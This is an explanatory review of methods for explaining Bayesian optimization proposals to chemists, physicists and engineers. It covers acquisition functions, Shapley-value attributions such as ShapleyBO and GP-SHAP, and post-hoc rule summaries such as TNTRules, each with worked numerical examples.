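# Explaining Bayesian optimization recommendations to domain scientists

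## How Bayesian optimization proposes an experiment, and what there is to explain

Bayesian optimization (BO) finds good settings for a process when every trial is expensive. It uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next experiment, or the next few. Chemists use it to raise reaction yields, materials scientists to grow better thin films, and engineers to tune machines. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for scientists, traces it to early work by Kushner, Mockus and Zhilinskas. Computer scientists took it up widely around 2010, and natural scientists a few years later.

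Bayesian optimization proposes a recipe, such as a solvent, a temperature and an amount of each reagent, usually without giving reasons. A chemist who finds the recipe odd must decide, with little information, whether to spend laboratory time testing it or overrule it. Several research groups have therefore developed ways to explain the proposals. An explanation should describe the calculation that produces a proposal, so readers need to understand that calculation to judge this work.

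### The loop

*Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the laboratory of Abigail Doyle, whose group wrote an open-source BO program called EDBO. The chemists wanted more product from a Mitsunobu reaction, a common type that tends to give moderate yields. With their starting materials, it gave a 60% yield under the standard conditions at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. They decided to vary seven things: the identity and amount of each of two reagents, the solvent, the concentration and the temperature. Even with only a handful of options for most of these, there were 180,000 possible recipes.

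The chemist first runs some experiments to give the model data. In the Mitsunobu case these were recipes picked at random, and the chemists ran ten reactions at a time. The program then fits the surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the yield of any untried recipe and how uncertain that prediction is. Next it applies an acquisition function, a formula that turns each prediction into a score, and proposes the recipe with the highest score. The chemist runs that recipe and adds the measured yield to the data, and the program refits the surrogate and scores the recipes again. The whole sequence of experiments towards one objective is called a campaign. It ends when results stop improving, when they are good enough, or when the budget runs out. The Mitsunobu campaign took four rounds, 40 reactions in all, and found three recipes with a yield of 99%.

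Doyle's group also compared EDBO with expert chemists. The researchers measured the yield of another reaction under all 1,728 conditions in a search space and turned the data into a computer game. Fifty chemists played, each able to choose five experiments per "workday" for 20 workdays, and the researchers ran EDBO on the same game 50 times. The program's average passed the chemists' average within three workdays, and it found the best conditions in every run. Many chemists stopped early because they were convinced they had already found the best conditions. In the first round, though, the chemists picked better conditions than the program did. They had knowledge of chemistry that the program lacked, so a chemist who doubts a proposal, especially an early one, may be right.

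### The surrogate: a mean and an uncertainty

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For each recipe, it gives a mean μ, which is the predicted yield, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. If the model suits the reaction, the true yield lies within 2σ of μ about 95% of the time.

Both μ and σ depend on the assumption that similar recipes give similar yields. Close to a recipe that the chemist has already run, μ stays near the measured yield and σ is small. Far from any measurement, σ is large. The distance over which σ grows depends on a length scale, which the program normally estimates from the data. With few data, that estimate can be poor, which makes σ too large or too small.

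Far from the data, μ also returns towards a baseline that someone chose beforehand, often a constant. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) shows that raising the baseline makes untested regions look more promising, so the search spreads out, and that lowering it keeps the search near the best results so far. The paper reports a study in which researchers redrew the baseline at random before each experiment, between the worst and the best result to date. On a test function, this could move the next proposal away from a minor peak and towards the unexplored region that held the true optimum. In the laboratory, the researchers used the same procedure to grow high-quality strontium titanate films after only 44 runs. A proposal may therefore depend as much on the baseline as on any measurement, and an explanation that mentions only temperature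 and solvent leaves this out.

Two runs of the same recipe rarely give exactly the same yield, and the standard deviation of that scatter is the measurement noise. It is separate from σ, which describes uncertainty about the underlying yield. Repeating a recipe reduces σ but not the noise.

### Two ways to score a candidate, and a measure of information

A recipe can score high because the surrogate predicts a good yield or because that prediction is uncertain. Choosing a recipe for its predicted yield is exploitation, and choosing it for its uncertainty is exploration. Acquisition functions differ in how they combine predicted yield and uncertainty.

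The upper confidence bound simply adds them:

UCB = μ + 2σ

This is an optimistic estimate, the yield one would get if things went rather well. The 2 is a convention (the default in the example code of Yu and colleagues) that a user can change. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analyzed a version in which the multiplier grows slowly as the campaign goes on. They proved that, for commonly used Gaussian processes, the average gap between the chosen results and the best possible result shrinks towards zero. In their experiments, the rule worked better when they reduced its exploration setting to a fifth of what the theory recommended, so choosing the multiplier is still a matter of judgment.

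Expected improvement asks instead by how much, on average, a recipe would beat the best yield so far. A result below the best counts as zero improvement, not as a loss. Write y* for the best yield so far and z = (μ − y*)/σ. Then

EI = (μ − y*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The score is large when μ is above y*, and it can also be large when μ is lower but σ is big enough to make a pleasant surprise likely. Wakabayashi and Otsuka call expected improvement the standard starting point in materials research, and EDBO uses a version of it that proposes several experiments at once.

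Neither formula measures information, although people often describe BO as a search for informative experiments. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about some stated quantity from running an experiment. For the function that the surrogate models, here the yield as it depends on the recipe, Srinivas and colleagues give a formula that reduces, for one measurement, to

information gain = ½ ln(1 + σ²/σₙ²)

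where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise. The reasoning behind it is short. Before the experiment, the result the chemist will read off the instrument has variance σ² + σₙ², part ignorance and part noise. If the chemist already knew the true yield, only the noise σₙ² would remain. For normal distributions, uncertainty in the sense of information theory is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant, and subtracting one from the other leaves the formula.

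The information gained from an experiment does not depend on the predicted mean μ. When the noise is the same everywhere, the most informative single experiment is the one with the largest σ, however bad its predicted yield. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a rule that always picks this experiment makes no use of the measured results. A chemist could list all the experiments before entering the laboratory, provided that the settings of the Gaussian process stay fixed. The rule is a good way to learn the function everywhere, since it gains at least 63% of the information that the best possible set of experiments would give, but it is wasteful for finding the best recipe. Srinivas and colleagues also tested several rules for finding the hottest spot in a building, using temperature readings from 46 sensors. The confidence bound and expected improvement clearly did better than picking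 the largest uncertainty.

### Three candidates

An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose the best yield so far is 68%, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and three recipes are left to choose from.

| Candidate | μ | σ | Confidence bound | Expected improvement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 74 | 2.17 | 0.35 |
| B | 60 | 8 | 76 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
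| C | 55 | 3 | 61 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

The confidence bound picks B and expected improvement picks A from the same surrogate and data, so the difference comes only from the scoring rule.

Both choices are reasonable. Recipe A has an 84% chance of a true yield above 68%, though probably not far above. Recipe B has only a 16% chance, but the gain could be large if it succeeds. Expected improvement weights the possible gains by their probability and picks A. The confidence bound gives more weight to uncertainty and picks B with a multiplier of 2, but it would pick A with any multiplier below about 1.67.

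The last column reflects how much a measurement would reduce σ at the recipe itself. Running B would reduce it from 8 to about 1.9, running A from 2 to 1.4, and running C from 3 to 1.7. B is therefore the most informative experiment. The confidence bound also picks B, but this rule does not maximize information gain. If B's predicted yield were 57 instead of 60 and nothing else changed, its confidence bound would fall to 73 and the rule would pick A, even though the information gain from B would still be 1.42. Similarly, C is more informative than A but ranks last under both rules.

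*Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) says that the acquisition function describes, loosely speaking, how "informative" BO considers a setting to be. This does little harm as a gloss, but a chemist who took it literally would think that A would give more information than C. The paper mainly uses a confidence bound, and the table shows that even this rule ranks A above C, although C would give more information.

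Some acquisition functions do score experiments by the information they should provide, but about something narrower than the yield of every recipe. When someone calls a proposal informative, it therefore helps to ask what the information is about. Entropy search scores an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty about which recipe is optimal, and max-value entropy search by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the optimal yield. C would probably score poorly under either rule, because its predicted yield is more than four standard deviations below the best result so far. Measuring C would help to settle its own yield, which few people need to know. It could still be useful if C resembled a more promising recipe, because the surrogate model uses each result to predict the yields of similar recipes.

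Passing over B isn't a fault in expected improvement either, because the rule is designed to find a better yield. Yu and colleagues note that if every outcome were worth the same to the scientist, the task would reduce to Bayesian experimental design, where one chooses experiments purely to learn. BO also has an objective, and a rule may give up information to reach it. Problems start when the scientist thinks the campaign is mapping the reaction but the rule is refining one good recipe, or the reverse.

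### What a scientist may want explained

"Explain this recommendation" can mean at least three things, and the example helps to keep them apart.

A chemist may want to understand the surrogate's predictions, such as why the predicted yield at B is 60% and why the uncertainty there is so large. The explanation depends on the yields of nearby recipes and on the model's assumptions, such as the baseline it uses and how quickly it lets the yield change with temperature. This explanation can be useful even if nobody intends to run B, because it may show which parameters drive the reaction.

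A scientist may also ask why B came out ahead of A. The explanation then has to include the acquisition function, because both rules in the table start from the same predictions and reach different proposals. If a chart correctly shows that the choice of solvent raises the predicted yield at B, a chemist could easily take this as the reason for the proposal, when B was chosen for its uncertainty, despite its modest predicted yield. For this reason Rodemann and colleagues apply Shapley values, which divide a score among the parameters, to the acquisition score as well as the prediction. Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, likewise show the predicted result, its uncertainty and the acquisition score separately. Their users are physicists who choose laser pulses for fusion experiments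 and get 5 to 10 shots a day on a few days a year.

The scientist may also ask how the campaign as a whole has gone, including whether it has covered the search space or stayed in one corner, when the yields stopped rising, and whether the model's predictions improved along the way. Answering these questions requires looking at more than one proposal. Humer, Nicholls and colleagues (2024) built an analysis tool with chemists at Bayer. In *CIME4R*, they list the tasks such a tool should support, including following the optimization's progress and understanding the model's predictions. They also want chemists to be able to see whether a model is exploring unseen regions or working within areas already known to be good.

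All three requests go beyond what ordinary methods for explaining machine-learning models were designed to do, which is mostly to explain one output of one known model. *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) notes that BO makes a sequence of decisions in search of an unknown optimum and returns a set of parameter values, sometimes more than 25. The surrogate is also only an approximation of the real process. An explanation can have perfect fidelity, meaning that it exactly matches what the surrogate or the scoring rule computes, even when the surrogate is wrong about the chemistry.

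### Who asks, and when

The chemist in the example runs the loop and has to decide about each proposal before the next experiment. An online explanation, given during the campaign, helps the chemist understand the next proposal. Many engineers instead receive the finished result of an optimization that they did not run. Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025), in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, describe such experts in engine calibration and laser alignment, often with little background in computer science. They need to know how far they can move each parameter without spoiling the result, and whether there are good settings elsewhere. A post-hoc explanation, which describes the search space after the campaign has ended, is meant for them.

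The same people can fall on both sides of this division. Humer and colleagues found that chemists want help with the next batch during a campaign and, afterwards, a review of what worked and whether bias in the choices, their own or the model's, led to a poor result.

Explaining why the program proposed a past experiment requires the surrogate as it stood at that round. Suppose the chemist did run B, and the yield was a disappointing 58%. B had been attractive because its uncertainty was 8, but running the experiment reduced that to below 2. In the final surrogate, B therefore looks like a pointless experiment, and even an accurate description of the final search space won't show why the program proposed it. The earlier surrogate can be recovered from a saved copy or by refitting the model to the earlier data with the earlier settings.

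Tracing a proposal back in this way also requires knowing how it was chosen. A selector is the procedure that turns the results so far into the next proposal. Some selectors are fixed, meaning that a person wrote the rule, as with the confidence bound and expected improvement. Others are learned through training, usually on earlier optimization tasks, and may have no short formula against which to check a proposal.

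In practice, an optimizer can combine trained and hand-written components. Meta-Bayesian optimization trains the surrogate, the acquisition function or both on related tasks. In the fusion work of Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, only the surrogate is trained, using a neural network that learns from earlier data or simulations. The acquisition function is a hand-written version of expected improvement. A physicist may have no simple account of where μ and σ come from, but can still put them into the formula and check that the proposed pulse has the higher score. If the acquisition function is trained, the physicist can't make that check and has to test the selector's behavior instead.

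## Attributing a proposal to its parameters, and to predicted value or uncertainty

When the acquisition function is an explicit formula, a scientist can work out how much each parameter contributed to a candidate's score, and whether it did so through the predicted result or through the uncertainty. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here it divides the proposed experiment's score among the parameters.

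### Dividing a score among parameters

The method needs a score for the case where only some of the parameters have their proposed settings, and this score is usually an average. For temperature alone, one holds temperature at its proposed setting, varies every other parameter over the search space, and averages the scores of the resulting recipes. v(S) denotes this average when the parameters in the set S are held at their proposed settings. It equals the average score over the whole search space when S is empty, and the proposal's score when S contains every parameter.

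Holding one more parameter changes the average, and the size of the change often depends on which parameters are held already. A catalyst may do little in a cold reaction and a great deal in a hot one. The Shapley value handles this by going through every order in which one could fix the parameters and averaging the change that each parameter makes when its turn comes. For parameter j out of p parameters,

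φⱼ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other parameters, and |S| is the number of parameters in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the parameters in S come before j. With two parameters there are two orderings, each with a weight of one half.

Two properties of this formula matter for Bayesian optimization. The first is efficiency, which means that the shares add up exactly to the proposal's score minus the average score. The second is linearity. If a score is a weighted sum of two quantities, then a parameter's share of the score is the same weighted sum of its shares of the two quantities:

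φⱼ(a v₁ + b v₂) = a φⱼ(v₁) + b φⱼ(v₂)

Linearity describes how the formula divides a total. It holds however irregular the surrogate's predictions are.

Rodemann and colleagues built ShapleyBO, their method for explaining acquisition scores, on this property. The paper treats problems where a low result is good, so its confidence bound is μ − λσ and the optimizer proposes the setting with the lowest score. The multiplier λ sets how much uncertainty counts. Since the score is a weighted sum of μ and σ, each parameter's share splits in two:

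φⱼ(score) = φⱼ(μ) − λ φⱼ(σ)

The first term is the part of the share that comes from exploitation, and the second is the part from exploration. In the published version of the paper, the score measures how "attractive" a setting is, rather than how "informative" it is, as in an earlier version.

### An example with an impurity

Suppose a chemist wants to reduce an impurity, measured in milligrams per gram of product, by changing the temperature and the amount of catalyst. The program uses the score μ − 2σ and has proposed a recipe. The Shapley formula uses the averages below, which are invented for this example.

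| Held at the proposed setting | Average μ | Average σ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 6 | 38 |
| Temperature | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Catalyst | 46 | 9 | 28 |
| Both | 30 | 10 | 10 |

If the chemist fixes the temperature first, the average predicted impurity falls from 50 to 40, a change of −10. If the chemist fixes the catalyst first, fixing the temperature afterwards lowers the average from 46 to 30, a change of −16. The temperature's share is the mean of these two changes, −13. The same steps for the catalyst give changes of −4 and −10, so its share is −7. The two shares add up to −20, the whole difference between the average recipe and the proposal.

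Fixing the temperature changes the uncertainty σ by −1 if it is fixed first and by +1 if it is fixed second, which averages to a share of 0. Fixing the catalyst raises σ by 3 if it is fixed first and by 5 if it is fixed second, so its share is +4. The score subtracts 2σ, so the catalyst's effect on uncertainty contributes −8 to the score.

| Parameter | From predicted impurity | From uncertainty | Share of the score |
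|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −13 | 0 | −13 |
| Catalyst | −7 | −8 | −15 |
| Total | −20 | −8 | −28 |

The shares add up to −28, the proposal's score of 10 minus the average score of 38. Lower scores are better here, so negative shares improve the proposal's score.

The program chose the temperature for its predicted result. Exploration accounts for just over half of the catalyst's share, 8 parts out of 15. A chart that explained only the predicted impurity would give the temperature almost twice the weight of the catalyst, although the catalyst contributed more to the score. A chemist who thinks the catalyst has little effect on the impurity might reject the proposal because of that chart. If the chart also separated predicted value from uncertainty, the same chemist could see that the program proposed this amount of catalyst largely because the result is uncertain.

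The order of the two parameters depends on the multiplier. With λ = 1, the catalyst's share would be −11 and the temperature would come first; with λ = 1.5, the two would tie. The temperature's zero is the average of a decrease and an increase of the same size, so it does not mean that the temperature has no effect on the uncertainty.

### How ShapleyBO computes the shares

Two parameters require four averages, and each added parameter doubles that number. A problem with 25 parameters would need more than 33 million, each taken over a large part of the search space. ShapleyBO therefore estimates the shares by sampling. Rodemann and colleagues describe the procedure in the earlier version of their paper.

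The program first retrieves the proposal and the surrogate from the round the user wants explained. It then draws 1,000 random recipes per parameter to represent the search space.

To estimate the temperature's share, the program picks a random recipe and a random order of the parameters, then builds two hybrid recipes. In both, parameters before temperature in the order take the proposal's settings, and those after it take the random recipe's. The hybrids differ only in temperature, which comes from the proposal in one and from the random recipe in the other. The difference between the surrogate's outputs for the two hybrids is one estimate of the temperature's contribution. Averaging over many draws brings the estimate close to the Shapley value. The program does this for μ and for σ, then combines the results using λ.

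The efficiency property provides a check on whether the program has made enough draws. The estimated shares should add up to the proposal's value minus the average, and any difference is an error. Rodemann and colleagues accept the estimate if this error is smaller than the smallest gap between any two parameters' shares. In that case, assigning the whole error to one parameter would not change the ranking. The check is not conclusive, because an overestimate for one parameter can cancel an underestimate for another.

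Newer work tries to reduce the sampling needed to estimate Shapley values. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses Bayesian experimental design, and *ShapleyOG* (2026) estimates the values adaptively with Gaussian processes. Researchers can therefore use the same tools to choose laboratory experiments and to choose which averages to compute.

### Tests on functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real chemical reaction, so Rodemann and colleagues first tried ShapleyBO on invented functions. One was a four-dimensional bowl,

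f = θ₁² + 2θ₂² + 3θ₃² + 4θ₄²

with each parameter between −5.12 and 5.12 and the lowest point at zero. The fourth parameter affects the result most and the first affects it least. At the lowest point, the exact Shapley values of f are about −8.7, −17.5, −26.2 and −35.0, in the same proportions as the coefficients. The researchers ran the optimizer 30 times from different starting points, with 60 evaluations per run, once with λ = 1 and once with λ = 10.

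The shares grew from the first parameter to the fourth, as they should. This is a fairly easy test, however, because each parameter in the bowl has its own term, so its contribution to f is the same in whatever order one fixes the parameters. Averaging over orders matters when parameters interact, as the temperature and catalyst did in the impurity example.

More surprisingly, uncertainty counted slightly against the proposals in the 59th iteration, because their σ was lower than that of the average setting. The optimizer still selected them because their predicted results were good enough to outweigh the reduced exploration. With λ = 1, the proposals scored −1.4 on average, compared with 71.1 for the search space as a whole. With λ = 10, the averages were −19.8 and 24.6. The gap was smaller because the larger multiplier gives a larger bonus to uncertain settings elsewhere in the search space.

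With λ = 1, the contributions of the predicted result (μ) and the uncertainty (σ) stayed roughly constant throughout the run. With λ = 10, the optimizer explored widely at first, and the four parameters had similar shares. Later, the predicted result contributed more than the uncertainty, and the parameters' shares diverged as they had with λ = 1. A user who knows only that λ is 10 could therefore mistake a late proposal, driven mainly by the predicted result, for exploration.

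Uncertainty can still decide the choice when the chosen recipe's σ is below the average. In the yield example, recipe B (μ = 60, σ = 8) beat recipe A (μ = 70, σ = 2) under the bound μ + 2σ. If the average σ over the whole search space were 12, B's uncertainty shares would add up to −4 and count against it, even though B beat A only because it was more uncertain. The shares explain why B differs from an average recipe, but the chemist may want to know why it beat the runner-up.

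Computing the shares for both recipes solves this problem. Both sets of shares start from the same average, so the differences between them add up to the difference between the two scores. B loses 10 points to A on predicted yield and gains 12 on uncertainty, so it is ahead by 2. The differences for each parameter show which settings produced the gain.

### Separating ignorance from noise

More experiments reduce σ but not the measurement noise, and most people would rather have a process that gives consistent results. Some acquisition functions therefore penalize noise:

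score = μ − τσ + αε

Here ε is the estimated noise at a setting, which the optimizer updates as results come in, and τ and α are weights. Lower scores are again better, so a large σ improves a proposal's score and a large ε worsens it. The formula is still a sum, so ShapleyBO can divide it into three parts.

Rodemann and colleagues tested this on the function θ₁² + 2θ₂², with each parameter between −15 and 15. The function depended twice as strongly on the second parameter, but the noise depended a hundred times more strongly on the first. They averaged the shares over 60 iterations and 30 runs.

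| Parameter | Predicted result | Reducible uncertainty | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −48.5 | +4.2 | −87.3 | −131.6 |
| Second | −157.7 | +6.9 | +0.2 | −150.6 |

The two parameters look about equally important by their totals, but the split shows that the optimizer chose the second parameter's value almost entirely for its predicted result, whereas about two thirds of the first parameter's share came from avoiding noise. This agrees with how the researchers built the function. The first parameter's noise share was only −13.9 in the first iteration and −37.7 in the second, so a split from the start of a campaign can differ considerably from the average over the whole run.

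Reducible uncertainty contributed little, and its contribution counted against the proposals. Here too, the optimizer mostly did not choose settings for their high σ.

The earlier version of the paper also divides the reducible uncertainty. As the previous section described, a Gaussian process's predictions return to a chosen baseline when they are far from the data. Rodemann and colleagues refit the surrogate with a range of baselines and measure how far the predictions move. If they move a lot, part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model, and the ordinary σ does not include that part. The technique works only for functions of one parameter so far, so it cannot yet show which of several parameters is responsible.

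### Why expected improvement does not split cleanly

Expected improvement also looks like a sum of two parts:

EI = (μ − y*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − y*)/σ

Shapley values can divide each term among the parameters, and by linearity a parameter's values for the two terms add up to its value for the whole acquisition function. Both terms depend on μ and σ, because z contains both, so the first term is not purely exploitation, nor the second purely exploration.

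Recipe A from the yield example, where the best yield so far was 68, shows the difficulty.

| Recipe | μ | σ | First term | Second term | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 1.68 | 0.48 | 2.17 |
| A with more uncertainty | 70 | 4 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 2.79 |
| A with a higher prediction | 72 | 2 | 3.91 | 0.11 | 4.02 |

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the supposed exploitation term, although the predicted yield stays the same. Raising the predicted yield by two points cuts the supposed exploration term by more than three quarters, although the uncertainty does not change. A chemist who read the second term as the amount of exploration would draw the wrong conclusion from the last row.

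A confidence bound gives uncertainty a fixed weight. With a multiplier of 2, one extra point of σ always raises the score as much as two extra points of predicted yield. Under expected improvement, the weight varies from recipe to recipe. For small changes it equals φ(z)/Φ(z), which is about 0.29 points of predicted yield per point of σ for A and 1.5 for B. No single multiplier can therefore convert a parameter's share of σ into its share of the score, so Rodemann and colleagues limit the split to acquisition functions that are sums. ShapleyBO can still divide the total score of any acquisition function among the parameters.

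One can also explain the surrogate's predictions rather than the score. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, whose fusion optimizer uses a version of expected improvement, showed physicists attributions for two candidate laser pulses. They used Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model to the surrogate's behavior near one point. The physicists used the attributions to check whether the suggested pulse settings fitted known physical sensitivities. This is a sensible test of what the surrogate has learned about the physics, but it does not show how much of a pulse's score came from uncertainty.

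### How certain is an attribution?

The shares so far have all been single numbers, but they come from a surrogate that may have been fitted to only a few experiments. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, developed GP-SHAP, which attaches an uncertainty to every share.

A Gaussian process describes many functions that could have produced the data, some more probable than others. Each function would give its own averages and hence its own Shapley values. GP-SHAP computes the resulting distribution of Shapley values without drawing functions one at a time, because a Shapley value is a weighted sum of averages, and weighted sums of normally distributed quantities are also normally distributed. The center of the distribution is the ordinary Shapley value of μ, and its width shows how much uncertainty about the Shapley value remains given the data.

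This width differs from the uncertainty share in ShapleyBO, though the two are easy to confuse. Chau and colleagues prove that the variance of a Shapley value generally differs from the Shapley value of the variance. Suppose a process has two possible temperatures and two catalysts, and σ is the same for all four recipes. Fixing the temperature then doesn't change the average σ, so the temperature's share of the uncertainty is zero. Yet the surrogate's estimate of the temperature's effect may be quite uncertain. If it predicts that the higher temperature lowers the impurity by 5 relative to the average, with a standard deviation of 3, GP-SHAP would report a share of −5 ± 3.

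ShapleyBO's uncertainty share shows whether the choice of temperature made the proposal more exploratory, while the width of the GP-SHAP attribution shows whether to believe the surrogate's predictions about temperature. This width matters especially early in a campaign, when a chemist may be about to overrule a proposal because an attribution looks wrong. If the attribution has a wide range, it may conflict with the chemist's knowledge only because the surrogate has too little data.

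Chau and colleagues illustrated the method on ordinary prediction tasks. In one prediction from a model trained on data from 569 breast-cancer patients, the perimeter and fractal dimension of the tumor cells contributed about equally. The contribution of the fractal dimension was much more uncertain, which a plain bar chart of Shapley values would not have shown.

The patients' data had 30 features, which form over a billion groups, so the researchers had to sample the groups. Sampling adds error, which an extended version of the method includes. The researchers compared the two sources of error on California housing data with eight features. The sampling error was the same size for every feature, while the uncertainty from the Gaussian process differed between features. More data and more sampled groups generally reduced both, and the sampling error fell faster. An optimization campaign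 can usually add computation but not many more experiments, so the uncertainty that remains will often come from the surrogate.

### The bound that CoExBO explains

In *Looping in the Human*, Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024) brought GP-SHAP into Bayesian optimization with a system called CoExBO, which they tried with battery researchers. Each round, it offers two candidates, one from an ordinary upper confidence bound and one from a version that also accounts for the expert's earlier preferences. The expert sees Shapley values for the acquisition score and for the surrogate's mean and standard deviation at both points, then picks one to test. CoExBO also uses these Shapley values to choose which two parameters to show on its maps of the surrogate.

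In one example with battery electrolytes, the ordinary candidate had the higher score. The lithium salt LiPF₆ had more weight in the other candidate's attributions, which fits what chemists know about conductivity. An expert could reasonably prefer either candidate, and the display shows the disagreement.

The shares do not quite divide the confidence bound, however. To reduce the computation, Adachi and colleagues replace the average score for a group of parameters S with an upper bound on it:

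v(S) = average of μ + √β × √(average of σ²)

The averages are over recipes that share the proposal's settings for the parameters in S, and √β multiplies the uncertainty. ShapleyBO would use the average of σ in the last term. The square root of the average of σ² is never smaller than the average of σ, and it is larger whenever σ varies.

The difference can change the sign of an explanation. If σ is 2 in half of the search space and 10 in the other half, its average is 6, but its root mean square is about 7.2. For a proposal with σ = 7, the uncertainty shares would add up to +1 under ShapleyBO's definition, which makes the proposal look slightly exploratory, but to about −0.2 under the bound, which makes it look slightly unexploratory.

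In CoExBO, the formula that Adachi and colleagues give for the bound's uncertainty term has the same form as GP-SHAP's formula for the variance of an averaged prediction. This differs from the average of the variances because errors partly cancel when predictions are averaged. If the errors in the two halves of the search space above were independent, and the same throughout each half, the formula would give about 5.1, which is below the true average of 6 and so not an upper bound. The order of the most important parameters may well be the same under all three definitions. A small exploration share is less dependable, and a user would need to know which definition the software follows before interpreting its sign.

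### Proposing only what people can interpret

Attribution methods explain a proposal that the optimizer has already chosen. Another approach is to limit the search to regions that people can interpret. According to Adachi and colleagues, Li and Adams (2020) did this by adding explainability to the optimization as a hard constraint.

This guarantees that every proposal meets the chosen standard, whereas an attribution may itself be hard to interpret. Adachi and colleagues object that the constraint may restrict the search too much, and that the method is not guaranteed to find the best setting overall. If the best recipe lies outside the permitted region, more experiments will not find it. That limitation may be acceptable for a process that operators must understand and maintain, but it is harder to accept in a search for new materials, where the scientist may be hoping to find an unfamiliar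 recipe.

A softer approach, taken in *Sparse Bayesian Optimization*, adds a penalty that steers the search towards sparse configurations, for uses such as recommendation systems where people want settings that are simple to interpret. A complicated configuration can still be chosen if its result is good enough to outweigh the penalty. Attributions can also guide the search, as in *Interpretable SHAP-bounded Bayesian optimization for underwater acoustic metamaterial coating design* (Weeratunge, Robe and Hajizadeh, 2025), which uses them to bound the search for rubber-like coatings that absorb sound under water.

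A simpler recipe is easier to read, but the optimizer may still have picked it either for its predicted result or for its uncertainty.

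## Summarizing a finished run as rules, curves and formulas

Engineers often have to adjust the result of a finished run. For example, the optimizer may have tuned a laser on a simple simulator, while the engineer has to make the real laser work and may care about things the objective left out. A single best setting does not show which parameters to leave alone, how far the others can move, or where the alternatives are.

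Shapley values do not show this either, because they explain the score of a single setting. Several post-hoc methods instead summarize the whole search space, usually by describing the final surrogate.

### How TNTRules builds its rules

Chakraborty and colleagues designed TNTRules (for "tune, no-tune") for engineers in this position. Each rule gives a range for every parameter and the range of results to expect when the parameters stay within those ranges.

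The experiments from the run are unsuitable as data for such rules. There are few of them, and most lie close together because the optimizer concentrated on promising settings. They provide little information about the rest of the search space, where the engineer would look for alternatives.

TNTRules therefore creates its own data by drawing settings uniformly at random from the search space (1,000 of them in the tests on standard functions) and computing the surrogate's mean μ and standard deviation σ at each one. This covers the space evenly and requires no new experiments, but it adds no knowledge, so predictions far from the original experiments remain as uncertain as before.

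The program then groups the sampled settings by hierarchical clustering. Each setting starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the spread within clusters when combined. It compares settings by their parameter values, μ and σ together. This produces a tree with single settings at the tips and the whole sample at the root.

TNTRules divides the tree into clusters by splitting any branch whose predicted means have a variance above a threshold. A search algorithm chooses the threshold by trading off the quality of the rules against their number.

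Each remaining cluster becomes an IF-THEN rule. The IF part gives each parameter's range within the cluster. The THEN part gives the range from the lowest μ − 2σ to the highest μ + 2σ.

This produces far too many rules to read, so the program ranks them by a score called interestingness and discards those below a cutoff:

interestingness = 0.2 × coverage + 0.2 × support + 0.1 × confidence + 0.5 × relevance

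Coverage is the share of the search space inside the rule's ranges. Support measures how well the rule matches regions that contain sampled data, and confidence is support divided by coverage. Relevance, which has half the weight, is the highest log-likelihood that the Gaussian process gives to any point under the rule.

Chakraborty and colleagues intend relevance to pick out the regions most likely to contain an optimum. But a likelihood does not directly measure how good a predicted result is. It tends to be high where σ is small, so the measure probably works because the optimizer runs many experiments near good settings. It might therefore rank a good region too low if the optimizer ran few experiments there, even though an engineer would want to see that kind of alternative.

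For a single rule, TNTRules also tests how sensitive the surrogate's prediction is to each parameter and turns the result into instructions. In one example, for tuning a small neural network, the instructions were to leave four settings alone, try a batch size other than 64, and vary the number of training epochs between 19 and 49.

### A rule from six points

Suppose a chemist has finished a campaign to raise a reaction's yield by changing the temperature and the amount of catalyst. TNTRules would sample many settings, but six invented ones are enough to show the calculation.

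| Setting | Temperature (°C) | Catalyst (%) | μ | σ | μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 62 | 2.0 | 81 | 2 | 77 to 85 |
| Q | 66 | 2.6 | 84 | 1 | 82 to 86 |
| R | 70 | 2.2 | 84 | 3 | 78 to 90 |
| S | 86 | 4.0 | 60 | 9 | 42 to 78 |
| T | 92 | 4.8 | 61 | 10 | 41 to 81 |
| U | 97 | 4.3 | 59 | 11 | 37 to 81 |

The clustering joins P, Q and R in one branch and S, T and U in another. Let the threshold be a variance of 4. The predicted means of all six settings have a variance of about 134, so the program separates the two branches. Within the branches, the variances are 2 and about 0.7, so it splits no further. The two rules are:

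- IF the temperature is 62 to 70 °C and the catalyst is 2.0 to 2.6%, THEN the yield is 77 to 90%.
- IF the temperature is 86 to 97 °C and the catalyst is 4.0 to 4.8%, THEN the yield is 37 to 81%.

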